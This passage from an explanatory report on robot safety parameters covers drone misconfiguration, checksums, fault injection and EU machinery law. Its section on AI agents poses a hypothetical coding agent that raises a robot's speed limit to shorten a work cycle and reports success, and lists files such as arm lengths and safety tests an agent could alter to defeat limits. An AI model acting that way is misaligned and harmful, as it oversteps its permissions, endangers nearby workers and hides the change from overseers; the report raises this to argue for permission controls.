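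| Gain | Lean limit | Resulting lean | Thrust needed to keep height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80° | 46° | 1.4 times the weight |
| 6 | 45° | 45° | 1.4 times the weight |
| 6 | 80° | 72° | 3.2 times the weight |

The motors cannot hold the drone up here if the gain and the lean limit are both high, but a high value for either one is harmless if the other is low. ArduPilot has other safeguards that this calculation leaves out, but Han and colleagues found a similar figure in one search, which lowered the top of the lean range from 80 to 46.5 degrees.

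Testing every combination is impossible. Twenty parameters with only ten values each give 10²⁰ combinations. A simulated mission took at least 20 seconds, so running them one after another would take more than 60 trillion years. Han and colleagues therefore recorded 308,533 log entries from simulated flights and used part of this data to train a neural network to predict how the drone would move next. They then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixed and altered configurations and kept those for which the network predicted the largest deviation from normal flight.

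The method examined 46,500 configurations and flagged 2,319 as probably dangerous. Simulated flights confirmed 2,036 of these, or 88 per cent.

| Result in simulation | Configurations |
|---|---|
| Possible loss of thrust, with the motors at full power | 968 |
| Refused before take-off but accepted in flight | 564 |
| Large departure from the planned path | 500 |
| Crash | 2 |
| Stuck in one place | 2 |
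| Not confirmed | 283 |

The algorithm was searching for bad configurations, so these figures do not mean that one in 23 ArduPilot configurations is dangerous. In the simulator, most of the confirmed cases were less serious than a crash. But the researchers tried 106 of the configurations on real drones and reported that they caused departures from the path or crashes. In one test, a drone flew away from its planned route. The operator switched it to landing mode by remote control, but the drone was still flying with the same bad parameters, so it could not stabilise itself and kept going.

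Narrower ranges reduce the problem but restrict what the drone can do. Han and colleagues calculated a narrow set of ranges in which only one of 28 tested configurations was unstable, but this set cut the range of one parameter by almost half. In a wider set, 133 of 236 were unstable. Separate ranges can't fully solve the problem, because the highest safe gain depends on the lean limit. A better check would calculate the thrust that the gain and lean limit require together and reject any combination that needs more than the motors can deliver.

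### Refused on the ground, accepted in the air

ArduPilot could already detect that the 564 configurations in the table's second row were faulty. When an operator tried to start the motors with one of them, the software displayed a warning and blocked take-off. But if the operator sent the same values after take-off, the software accepted them, and the drone could become unstable or crash.

An operator may want to adjust a drone's response while watching it fly, so it is useful for the drone to accept changes in flight. But a bad value is much more dangerous in the air than on the ground. Applying the same check in flight should usually be safe, because the drone can reject the new value and keep using the old one. The main exception is when the drone is already unstable and a new value might be the only way to stabilize it.

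The study tested ArduPilot 4.0.3, a version from 2020, and reports no fix. Developers have released several major versions since, so the counts may be wrong for current ones. The distinction between checking a value at start-up and checking it on every change still applies to robots. A robot arm that checks its speed limit only at start-up could accept a wrong limit of 2.5 metres per second from a technician's tablet an hour later.

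### What carries over to robots run by AI

A robot's parameters follow much the same path as in these cases, from a person through a file and a program to a motor. Robots are much easier to test than spacecraft, because an engineer can load the real configuration and watch the machine move before anybody stands next to it. On a test bench, an engineer would probably notice within minutes if a filter removed nearly all of a joint's measured speed. But a maker can send one wrong value to thousands of robots in a single update, whereas the wrong Titan constant affected one launch.

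If a person takes three seconds to press the stop button, a humanoid walking at 1 metre per second will travel 3 metres first, and a kick will be over well before then. A safety analysis that relies on someone to stop a robot therefore needs stronger evidence that they will react in time than Boeing had for its pilots.

The MCAS error is easy to repeat with learned controllers, because many of them output small relative movements, such as "move the hand 1 centimetre to the left". If the only limit is 1 centimetre per command and the controller sends ten commands a second, the hand can travel a metre in ten seconds. If a new version sends fifty commands a second, the same limit allows five times the speed. The robot needs separate limits on speed and position that do not depend on how often the controller sends commands.

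A learned controller may also reach its limits more often than a scripted one. Experiments by Morton and colleagues and by Wilkinson and colleagues give some support for this, because their simulated robots often broke limits without a safety filter. But both groups chose difficult tasks, and neither tested a scripted controller on them.

A network could plausibly learn to output commands above its speed limit. If developers clip its commands at 1 radian per second during training, an output of 4 has the same effect as an output of 1, so the network has no reason to avoid large outputs unless developers penalise them. If somebody then enters 10 as the limit on the real robot, an output of 4 reaches the motor unclipped, at four times the intended speed.

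Reaching a limit often also makes a wrong value easier to find. Suppose a speed limit is ten times too high. A scripted controller exceeds the intended limit on average once in 10,000 hours, and a learned one once in 10 hours (both figures are invented). The chance that the mistake shows up at least once in a 100-hour test is

scripted: 1 − e^(−100/10,000) = 1 per cent

learned: 1 − e^(−100/10) = 99.995 per cent

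The learned controller is more dangerous if nobody tests it, but a test is also far more likely to expose the error, provided the robot does the same kind of work in the test as it will later. Retraining can undo this advantage. If the first network never moved faster than 0.2 metres per second, a limit of 2.5 instead of 0.25 could go unnoticed for years, until an update installed a faster network.

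## Checking parameters and controlling who can change them

Functional-safety standards cover how reliably a machine's control system performs its safety functions. Because a test can miss a wrong limit, these standards require several checks between an engineer's calculation and the number stored in the machine.

ISO 13849-1 covers these checks under the heading "software-based manual parameterization". According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), the clause applies only when an authorised person sets the values, for example with a tool designated for the purpose. It does not apply to automated parameterisation, so it does not cover a program that adjusts a robot's limits by itself. A related standard, IEC 62061, has similar rules, which were expanded in its second edition (IEC, 2021). The amended version has separate clauses on verifying the tool and on carrying out the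 parameterisation (IEC, 2026).

### One speed limit from calculation to test

Suppose a robot's hand is 0.8 metres from the elbow and must not move faster than 0.25 metres per second. The drive measures the speed of the elbow motor, which turns 100 times for each turn of the joint. If the other joints are still, the limit for the motor is

(0.25 / 0.8) × 100 × 60 / (2π) = 298 revolutions per minute

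An engineer adds a zero by mistake and types 2,980, which would let the hand move at 2.5 metres per second.

SEW-EURODRIVE, a German maker of motor drives, publishes the procedure for setting such limits in one of its safety modules. Its *Test concept and test procedure* allows for faults in both the laptop and the program that sets the parameters. This is sensible because even well-written software contains two to three errors per 1,000 lines, or 200 to 300 in a program of 100,000 lines, according to an estimate cited in *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019). The steps below combine SEW-EURODRIVE's procedure with a read-back, which ISO 13849-1 has long accepted as a way to confirm values set with an ordinary laptop.

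1. An engineer calculates the limit and writes 298 in the specification of the safety function. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires a review of this document before design work begins.
2. An authorised person connects the laptop to the drive and enters a password and the ID number printed on the module's safety key. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Parameterization procedure* also lets the user read the ID electronically and check that a light on the right device flashes. This prevents someone from changing the wrong drive.
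3. The program compares the parameters in the drive with those on the laptop. If they differ, the user chooses which set to use, according to SEW-EURODRIVE's *Parameterization procedure*. The program can't tell which set is right, so a technician with last year's file could bring back an outdated value.
4. The engineer types 2,980. The motor can turn at 3,000 revolutions per minute, so the range check accepts the number.
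5. The program sends the parameters to the drive and generates a checksum, a short number calculated from all of them. The drive now holds 2,980, exactly as typed.
6. The drive sends its stored values back, and the engineer confirms them.
7. Somebody tests the machine and completes an acceptance report.

Only the read-back and the physical test could reveal the extra zero. The read-back will reveal it only if the engineer compares the screen with the specification, because 2,980 matches what the engineer remembers typing. Neuron Automation, which makes programming software for safety controllers, likewise tells users to check that the value set is the one they intended, because its program runs on an "unsafe PC".

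A person can still overlook a difference, as the reviewer of the Titan constants did when the two printouts used different number formats. A better method is to have a second person type the value from the specification without seeing the first entry, and have software compare the two. If each person mistypes one value in 500 and their mistakes are independent, both will type the same wrong number less than once in 250,000 entries. The comparison won't catch an error in the specification itself, such as 2,980, because both people will copy it.

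### What a checksum proves

A checksum lets a computer check whether data have changed without comparing every value. The sender calculates it from the parameters, the receiver repeats the calculation, and the two results should match. Randomly scrambled data would pass a 32-bit checksum about once in 4.3 billion (2³²) attempts.

This protection is very strong, but it starts only after somebody has typed the value. If the engineer types 2,980, the laptop and the drive both calculate the checksum for 2,980, so the checksums match even if that value is wrong. The manual for one safety module, *BNI IOF-329-P02-Z038*, describes its checksum only as a way to detect transmission errors. Atlas Copco's *Check configuration parameters* tells users to verify the checksum to check that the parameters "are correct". That is reasonable for this product, because Atlas Copco supplies the values and forbids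 users to change them, but a match shows only that the customer has the values Atlas Copco intended to supply.

Safety engineers also protect the messages that safety devices exchange during operation. Hauke and colleagues list the faults they have to assume, including lost, repeated, delayed and corrupted messages. Sequence numbers, time stamps and checksums catch most of these. The errors that remain may use up only 1 per cent of the permitted rate of dangerous failures. For performance level d, that is at most

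0.01 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸ per hour

or one undetected error in 100 million hours. No comparable limit exists for typing errors, which are far more common.

A checksum is most useful after a physical test. If the acceptance report records the checksum, a later match shows that the robot still has the configuration that passed. A maker that updates 10,000 robots can test one thoroughly and use checksums to confirm that the others hold the same values. But a match does not reveal physical differences, such as a customer's heavier gripper or worn brakes.

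To find out which limit a robot is using, an engineer has to check the safety control board that enforces it. The robot-arm maker Universal Robots shows a four-character safety checksum on the robot's screen. A post on its forum, *Safety Checksum*, explains that files on the robot also contain the safety settings, along with a checksum in a different format. It warns that reading the checksum from the file is not safety-rated and distinguishes this value from the settings loaded in the safety control board.

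### Refusing to start

The simplest protection against a missing limit is a program that refuses to move without one. Engineers call such a program fail-closed. The difference can be as small as this, in the programming language Python:

```
speed = config.get("max_speed", 2.5)
speed = config["max_speed"]
```

If max_speed is missing, the first line uses 2.5 and the second stops the program with an error. A strict program should also reject names it does not recognise, so that it catches a misspelling such as "max_sped" even when the setting is optional and leaving it out is not an error.

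The range check should also accept a value only if it is above 0 and at most 1, which excludes the special value NaN ("not a number"). A check that only rejects values above 1 lets NaN through, because the comparison "NaN > 1" is false.

With strict loading, a software update that renames one setting can stop every robot in a warehouse, and staff under pressure may look for a way around the check. DGUV reports that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise people's motives for defeating safety functions. An error message that names the missing setting and the file it belongs in would help.

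### Units and firmware ceilings

A file can store the unit with the number, as in "140 N" instead of "140". A program that works in pounds of force then converts the value to 31.5 instead of reading it as 140 pounds. Some programming languages and libraries can also report an error when code adds a force to a speed. But many of them treat angles as plain numbers, so they don't detect a mix-up between degrees and radians unless the programmer has defined the two as separate units.

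A ceiling in firmware limits the harm from a wrong number in a file. The software in the drive or safety controller contains a maximum of its own and applies

limit in use = the smaller of the file's value and the ceiling

If a file contains 2.5 instead of 0.25, a ceiling of 1 metre per second limits the robot to that speed. This is still four times the intended speed, and nobody may notice the mistake. It is therefore better to reject the whole file when a value exceeds the ceiling. The ceiling does not help if someone types 0.52 instead of 0.25, because 0.52 is below it.

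The ceiling has to permit the fastest task any customer is allowed to run, so it protects people less on a general-purpose robot than on a machine built for one job. Its main advantage is that the maker sets it once and can test it for the whole product line, whereas customers may edit their files every week.

Physics supplies some ceilings for free. A wheeled robot on a level floor cannot brake harder than its tyres can grip:

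maximum deceleration = friction coefficient × 9.81

With a friction coefficient of 0.8, the maximum braking deceleration is about 7.8 metres per second squared. A program that checks values against this limit can reject a braking value of 20 as impossible, but it would still accept 5 for a robot that can only brake at 2.

### Measuring the limit on the real machine

A physical test has to try to exceed the limit. If the limit is 0.25 metres per second, the tester has to command perhaps 0.3, with nobody in reach, and see whether the safety controller stops the arm. The tester can measure the speed independently with a ruler and a video camera, because the robot's hand takes four seconds to travel one metre at 0.25 metres per second.

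If the robot's ordinary software also limits the hand to 0.25, the test's command for 0.3 never reaches the safety controller. The tester then has to raise the ordinary limit for a few minutes and restore it afterwards, and might leave it too high by mistake. Comparing checksums from before and after the test is a good way to confirm that the old file is back.

To test contact force, an engineer lets the robot strike an instrument with a spring about as stiff as the relevant part of the body. The result needs care. An instrument bolted to a table can't recoil as a standing person's chest does, so it measures a higher force:

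force = speed × √(effective mass of the robot × stiffness)

For the example arm with an effective mass of 12 kilograms, a speed of 0.58 metres per second and a chest stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, this gives about 319 newtons. The same blow exerts 280 newtons on a chest that is free to recoil. If the arm carries the heavier load from the earlier example, its effective mass is 20 kilograms and the instrument shows about 412 newtons. The engineer would see that something was wrong, even though the stored payload passed every range check. The test reveals the error only if the robot is carrying the heavier load during the test.

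Physical tests catch more kinds of mistake than any other check, but only in the postures and at the speeds tested. They also take time. According to *Safety parameters*, SEW-EURODRIVE's module clears its "validation" status after any parameter change, which is right in principle but gives engineers a reason to put off small corrections.

### Breaking the software on purpose

In fault injection, engineers deliberately corrupt a program or its data to see whether the safety mechanisms respond. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes fault injection on RAVEN II, an open-source research robot for remote surgery. The robot's control software receives the surgeon's movements over a network and sends commands to the motors. A separate industrial computer controls the brakes. If the software detects an excessive motor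 current, it stops sending a regular signal to this computer, which then puts the robot into an emergency stop.

The researchers identified 45 ways in which the robot might become dangerous or stop working. They then ran 2,146 experiments, inserting faults at 25 places in the software while the robot repeated a recorded surgical movement. Most of the faults had no visible effect or crashed the system before it logged the result. In 23 of the scenarios, the researchers corrupted the surgeon's inputs or the control calculations.

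| Outcome | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Unintended movement, collision or cable damage | 6 |
| Detected, followed by an emergency stop | 9 |
| Robot hung without apparent danger | 4 |
| No effect | 3 |

The published categories add up to 22, one fewer than the stated total. In one of the six dangerous scenarios, the researchers replaced the commands on their way to the motors with a constant value, and both arms jumped so abruptly that their cables broke. RAVEN II had no hardware that checked motor commands, so nothing after that point could catch the fault. In another, a false speed reading of zero made an instrument overshoot during start-up and hit the floor of the surgical field.

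Alemzadeh and colleagues also found that the robot's original specification required the industrial computer to monitor the motors and brakes, but the robot they tested lacked this feature. A review of the specification alone would not have revealed this. These results come from one research robot more than a decade ago and are limited evidence about current surgical products, but the method still works.

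Engineers can test parameter checks by deliberately damaging the limits file. On a test bench, they can delete a speed limit, shift it two spaces to the left, change its sign or multiply it by ten, then load each damaged file. The robot should refuse every such file or stop safely. If one runs without an error, engineers can see which check is missing. The test also covers the launch scripts and loaders, which a review of the limits file would skip.

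### What a proof can cover

Testing covers a finite number of cases, whereas a mathematical proof can cover all of them. Suppose an arm must stop within 0.15 metres. It reacts in 0.1 seconds, and its file may contain any speed limit up to 0.5 metres per second and any braking value of at least 2 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is

distance = speed × 0.1 + speed² / (2 × braking)

This grows with speed and shrinks with stronger braking, so the worst case is the highest speed with the weakest braking:

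0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.11 metres

One calculation therefore proves that every permitted combination is safe. For a more complicated rule, a program called a solver can search for a combination that breaks it, and can often prove that none exists.

As with the barrier function, the proof holds only if the real brakes are as strong as the file states. If the true braking value is 1, the arm needs 0.175 metres to stop. Somebody therefore has to measure the braking before relying on the proof, and again as the brakes wear.

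A simple calculation of this kind could have exposed the Titan error. A filter that removes the effect of sloshing fuel should pass on a steady roll rate almost unchanged, so its output divided by its input should be close to 1. With the invented constants from the earlier example, the mistyped value gives a ratio of 0.0036. Checking the ratio takes one line of code and doesn't require the correct value of any individual constant.

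The table sets the main errors against the checks. "Read-back" means comparing the values in the machine with the specification.

| Error | Strict loading | Range check or ceiling | Read-back | Checksum | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit missing, misnamed or never read | Usually | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Misplaced decimal point | No | If out of range | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wrong sign | No | Usually | Yes | No | Usually |
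| Wrong unit | If the file states units | If out of range | If the screen shows units | No | Yes |
| Outdated payload | No | No | If the specification is current | No | With the real load |
| Dangerous combination | No | No | No | No | If somebody tries it |
| Error in the specification | No | If out of range | No | No | Often |
| Data damaged in transfer | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
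| Accidental change after the test | No | If out of range | If repeated | Yes | If repeated |

The best way to catch dangerous combinations of values is to calculate their combined effect, as in the stopping-distance proof. The "yes" entries for physical tests assume that the tester deliberately tries to exceed the limit.

### Software that diagnoses and repairs configurations

When a robot misbehaves, an engineer may have hundreds of settings to examine. *CARE* (Hossen, Kharade and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that narrows the search. The researchers ran a simulated Husky, a wheeled robot, on 400 missions with randomly chosen settings. The tool used these data to identify which settings cause which results, and ranked the settings by how much the result changes on average when each one is changed.

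In one of the researchers' datasets, missions with more path-planning failures seemed more likely to succeed. Once they accounted for obstacles along the route, planning failures made success less likely. A tool that relied on correlation alone might have recommended the wrong setting.

CARE identified root causes with 95 per cent accuracy, and with 8 per cent less when the researchers reused its model on a different robot, the Turtlebot 3. These figures somewhat overstate how well it finds causes, because accuracy also counts every harmless setting that the tool correctly ignores. If 3 of 30 settings cause a fault, a tool that flags no settings is still 90 per cent accurate. The faults in these tests were failed missions and high energy use. A speed limit that is too high might help a robot finish its mission, so a tool trained on such results could rate it as an improvement.

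*RisConFix* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to change a drone's parameters during flight. The software checks for signs of trouble, such as the drone staying more than 10 metres off its planned path for more than ten readings in a row. It then sends the model the type of problem and each parameter's current value and recommended range. The model returns new values, which the software uploads to the drone. If the problem persists, the software tries again, up to five times.

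The researchers tested RisConFix on 1,421 bad configurations of the ArduPilot autopilot, apparently all in simulation. It repaired 97 per cent of them in an average of 1.17 attempts with a DeepSeek model, and 82 per cent in an average of 2.91 attempts with a Qwen model. The researchers did not compare it with the simpler remedy of restoring the default configuration, so the results do not show that a language model is necessary.

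RisConFix is promising for a drone at a safe height, which may have several seconds to recover, but it would act too late for an arm that reaches a person in half a second. The method also relies on the prompt to keep new values within range. The published algorithm uploads the model's answer without a separate check, so a program allowed to repair any parameter could also remove any limit. A few lines of ordinary code between the model and the autopilot could reject values outside the range and calculate whether the motors have enough thrust for the new combination.

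### Separating safety parameters from the network

The checks described so far are not designed to stop someone who is trying to defeat them. An ordinary checksum does not protect against a deliberate change, because whoever alters the file can calculate a new checksum to match. A digital signature is harder to forge because producing one requires a secret key. The robot can check the signature without holding that key, so the maker can keep the key on another computer.

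A robot's main computer is a poor place to keep the only copy of a safety limit. It runs many programs, some of which accept messages from a network, and an intruder who gains full control of it can change any file on its disk. The safety controller therefore needs its own processor and memory. It can send information to the main computer freely, but should accept a new limit only while the robot is at rest and after somebody has confirmed the change with a physical key or button on the machine.

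Universal Robots disclosed a flaw on 11 May 2026 that shows why this boundary matters. The flaw is in the Dashboard Server of PolyScope 5, the software that runs on the company's arms. Other computers can control the robot through this interface. According to Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), an attacker who can reach it over the network can run commands on the robot's operating system without a password. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The company fixed it in version 5.25.1.

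An attacker can use the flaw only if the interface is switched on and they can reach it. Universal Robots says its robots are not designed for direct access from the internet, and advises customers who cannot update immediately to switch the interface off or restrict it to trusted computers. When the company published its advisory, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had received no reports of attacks using the flaw.

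Vera Mens of the security firm Claroty, who found the flaw, is less reassured by the network requirement. She told SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* that factory networks often lack internal barriers, so they may not be difficult to get into. She thinks an attacker would at least gain complete control of one arm, which may endanger people, and could go on to take over a whole fleet.

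Universal Robots warns of a "compromise of the controller" but does not state whether an attacker could also change or disable the safety functions. If the safety control board keeps its own limits, an intruder can move the arm only within them. The arm could still injure someone, for example if it holds a blade and its limits were set for a padded gripper. If the intruder can change the limits, the arm could move as fast and push as hard as its motors allow. Customers have good reason to ask which is the case, because in 2017 the security company IOActive reported that attackers could remotely alter the safety settings of some collaborative arms.

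Functional-safety standards have been slow to deal with such attacks. ISO 13849-1 does not cover IT security, although the 2023 edition refers readers to other documents on it. It does require designers to restrict remote access by default, so that nobody can remotely start a dangerous movement while someone is near the machine unnoticed. IEC 62061 has referred to security requirements since 2021.

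### What an AI agent should not be able to write

An AI agent that writes robot code can remove a limit without hostile intent. Suppose a developer asks it to shorten an arm's work cycle from ten seconds to eight. The agent finds that the elbow's speed limit is causing the delay, raises the limit and reports success. An instruction not to change the limits makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it, so the agent's computer account should not have permission to change the files that set the limits.

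Blocking the limits file alone is not enough, because other files can have the same effect.

| File or setting | What a change could do |
|---|---|
| Parameters and firmware of the safety controller and drives | Raise or switch off the last limit before the motors |
| Joint limits, robot description and safety filter | Raise or switch off the limits in ordinary software |
| Launch scripts | Load a different limits file, or none |
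| Arm lengths, gear ratios and unit conversions | Make the calculated speed lower than the real one |
| Safety tests and recorded checksums | Let a wrong configuration pass |
| Passwords, signing keys and access permissions | Open all of the above |

A safety controller needs the arm lengths to calculate the speed of the hand. If an agent halves the stored distance between elbow and hand, from 0.8 to 0.4 metres, a controller enforcing a limit of 0.25 metres per second will let the hand move at 0.5. The speed limit has not changed, so a reviewer who looks only at the limits will not notice the problem.

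An agent still needs to edit some of these files to be useful, since a new gripper may require a new launch script. It can edit a copy and test it in simulation, where a mistake can't injure anyone. The real robot should accept the new files only if a person has signed them on a computer the agent can't use. A record of who approved each change helps investigators later, and some laws require one.

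Human approval is a weak check if the reviewer sees 50 changes a day. Software can help by calculating the effect of each change, so that the reviewer reads "maximum hand speed rises from 0.25 to 2.5 metres per second" instead of having to find one altered digit in a long file. Letting an agent lower the speed limit of a fixed arm without approval would usually be safe. But a lower torque limit in the knees could make a humanoid fall, and a lower torque limit on a mobile robot could lengthen its stopping distance. Any permission to lower limits without approval should therefore specify which limits it covers.

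## What laws and standards require of movement limits

It is good engineering practice for a robot maker to restrict who can change a speed limit and to record each change. From 20 January 2027, this will also be a legal duty in the EU under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. Machines that reached the market under the old directive before that date can stay in use and on sale.

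The regulation doesn't set force or speed limits for robots near people. Its Annex III lists general safety requirements, and manufacturers look for the figures in standards such as ISO 10218. If a product follows a harmonised standard, meaning one listed in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Heute's *Mähroboter*, an Austrian newspaper article on robot lawnmowers, explains that in practice manufacturers must prevent injuries, but the law doesn't prescribe a camera or any other particular sensor.

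### Who may change a setting

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules if the change could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The term "operator" includes anyone who installs, adjusts, maintains or repairs the machine.

The same section forbids uncontrolled parameter changes that could be dangerous. The 2006 directive already contained this rule. The new regulation repeats it for interruptions to the power supply or network, so it would cover a museum robot that returns to a faster default speed after a restart.

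The regulation is less clear about ordinary typing errors. An engineer who enters 2.5 instead of 0.25 with the right password has changed the parameter in a controlled way. The manufacturer may still be in breach, because it has to prevent dangerous changes by operators. But the regulation leaves the method to the manufacturer and to standards, so it does not specifically require a range check or a read-back. It does require the machine to be designed so that users can test the safety functions where applicable, and the manufacturer must supply any special equipment they need for this with the machine.

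Section 1.1.9 requires the manufacturer to identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. These data clearly include any stored speed limit that a safety function uses. The machine must also collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration, whether legitimate or not. This evidence does not have to include the old value, the new value or the name of the person who made the change. A log entry reading only "configuration changed on 3 March" might therefore meet the requirement but be of little help to an investigator.

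The log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale must cover the five years after each upload. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must also record data on the decisions of their safety software and keep it for one year. Both records serve only to prove compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so the regulation gives an injured person no right to see them. A year can also be short. Chinese newspapers took up the Xiangyang case nine months after the robot kicked the girl, and under the EU rules the robot's decision data could lawfully have been deleted about three months later.

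### Robots that learn and robots that travel

A self-evolving machine must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct it at all times. Heute gives the example of a mower that learns as it works but may not decide to mow the pavement. The rule is easy to apply to a mower, because the task is cutting grass and the space is the lawn. If the maker of a home humanoid defines the task as housework and the space as the home, the rule excludes very little. The robot could swing a frying pan next to a child and still be within its defined task and space. A narrower definition would protect people better but would also rule out many of the jobs people buy such a robot to do.

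The regulation also covers autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machines that can perform their essential safety functions without constant operator involvement. Depending on the risk assessment, such a machine must work in an enclosed and protected zone, detect nearby people, domestic animals and obstacles, or do both. Where relevant, it also needs a function that lets a supervisor watch it remotely. The supervisor may use this function only to start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position, so they can't use it to raise a speed limit. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive.

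The regulation requires remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control or an expected signal fails to arrive in time. A two-legged robot may fall if it stops this way, but the regulation also requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over. Where current technology can't fully meet a requirement, the manufacturer has to come as close as possible. ISO 25785-1, the unfinished standard for balancing robots, should eventually clarify how this applies to humanoids.

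The regulation excludes aircraft, including most drones, machines designed for temporary research use in laboratories, and household appliances covered by EU laws on low-voltage or radio equipment. Its recitals, which explain its purpose, give washing machines with Wi-Fi as an example of such appliances. It is unclear whether a humanoid robot that does housework would also count as one.

At trade fairs, exhibitors may show non-compliant machines if a sign makes this clear, but they must protect people during demonstrations. The justification, given in a recital, is that such displays present no safety risk. That is hard to accept after the humanoid thrashed on an exhibition floor in Beijing in August 2026.

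### When an integrator raises a speed limit

Take the arm from the earlier examples, which has an effective mass of 12 kilograms and a limit of 0.58 metres per second for contact with the chest. An integrator, a company that installs robots for customers, raises the limit to 1 metre per second to shorten the work cycle. The arm then hits a worker in the chest with a force of

1 × √(9.23 × 25,000) = 480 newtons

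instead of the permitted 280. Who is responsible under the regulation depends on what the integrator did before and what the manufacturer had planned for.

A bare robot arm is usually "partly completed machinery" because it can't yet perform a specific application. An integrator that adds a gripper, a program and protective devices becomes the manufacturer of the complete machine. The integrator must carry out the risk assessment and declare that the machine complies, so it would have to justify the limit of 1 metre per second itself.

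If another company built the complete machine and the integrator changed it later, the question is whether this was a "substantial modification". The change must meet three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

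A company that makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine. It must reassess the machine and declare, on its sole responsibility, that the machine complies. The table shows how these rules apply to several versions of the case.

| Situation | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The integrator built the complete machine around the arm | The integrator is the manufacturer |
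| The manufacturer let customers set any speed up to 1.5 m/s near people | Not a substantial modification, and the manufacturer has to justify that range |
| The manufacturer did not foresee 1 m/s, which requires a laser scanner wired into the safety controller | Substantial modification, so the integrator becomes the manufacturer |
| The manufacturer did not foresee 1 m/s, but a plain fixed fence would be enough | Probably not a substantial modification, although the risk has increased |
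| The integrator also imported or distributed the machine | The integrator becomes the manufacturer if the change might affect compliance |
| A private owner changes a robot for personal use | The owner has none of the manufacturer's duties |

The definition depends on what the change requires, so an integrator can't avoid responsibility by leaving out the scanner. But if the change requires only a fixed fence, an integrator could make a machine much more dangerous without becoming its manufacturer, because the fence would not involve the control system. National workplace and negligence law would have to cover such cases.

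The Machinery Regulation determines who must make a machine safe, but not who pays compensation for injuries. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, software counts as a product, and a company that substantially modifies a machine can be liable as its manufacturer. Courts can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses. An injured worker may therefore obtain the configuration record in a lawsuit, even though the Machinery Regulation gives only the authorities access to the logs it requires.

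### Who certifies AI that performs a safety function

Robots as such are not on the regulation's list of especially risky machinery, so manufacturers can usually certify them themselves. According to a European Parliament summary, six categories require the involvement of a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess machinery. Two of these categories concern machine learning: safety components with self-evolving behaviour, and machines with such systems built in. For a built-in system, the notified body has to assess only that system, not the whole robot.

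The notified body can examine a sample of the design, approve the manufacturer's quality system or check every machine individually. Manufacturers must involve a notified body even if they follow a standard. By contrast, makers of conventional safety controllers can certify their products without one if they fully apply suitable harmonised standards. The *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of the EU's Machinery Expert Group explain this rule for the part of the list that includes those controllers.

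A learned controller that only moves an arm needs no outside assessment if a conventional safety controller enforces the limits, but a learned camera system that decides when to stop for a person needs one if it counts as self-evolving. This fits the engineering principle that protection should not depend on the learned controller. The distinction is less clear for a humanoid, because the network that keeps it upright also keeps it from falling on people. If the manufacturer treats balancing as part of walking and not as a safety function, no notified body has to examine the network.

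The regulation also doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The testing company Intertek (2025) describes a debate among AI practitioners and lawyers, and argues that the term covers far more than many technologists would assume. On a narrow reading, it covers only machines that keep learning after sale, so a network that the maker trained and then froze would be exempt. On a broad reading, it covers any behaviour that came from training, which would include most modern systems for recognising people. The recitals mention machines that learn new actions, which favours the narrow reading. The broad reading would protect people better, since a frozen network can also fail to detect a person.

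The European Commission's official guide may settle the question. IBF Solutions, a company that sells machine-safety software, expects it in the fourth quarter of 2026, which would leave manufacturers at most a few months before the rules apply. Harmonised standards have also been slow, and in April 2026 the expert group was still waiting for the first decision listing them. Until then, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and consider the state of science, to avoid liability.

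### How the AI Omnibus changed the overlap with the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for high-risk AI, including AI safety components in machines. Manufacturers would have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, changed this on 27 July 2026, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

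The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, record-keeping and human oversight, as well as its duty to report serious incidents. The reporting duty could be the most useful addition for robots, because makers and operators have published so little about recent accidents. However, the reports would go to authorities, and the public might not see them.

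Industry had asked for this approach. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) argues that AI requirements for regulated products belong in the rules for each sector. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards, notes that the machinery amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. *AI Omnibus deal*, from the digital-rights group EDRi, objects to the amendment as part of a rollback of safeguards.

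Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* makes the critics' case with a hypothetical forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. The AI fails to recognise a worker, and no record shows why. The article calls the period until August 2028 a "two-year limbo" in which machinery has no equivalent AI-specific rules.

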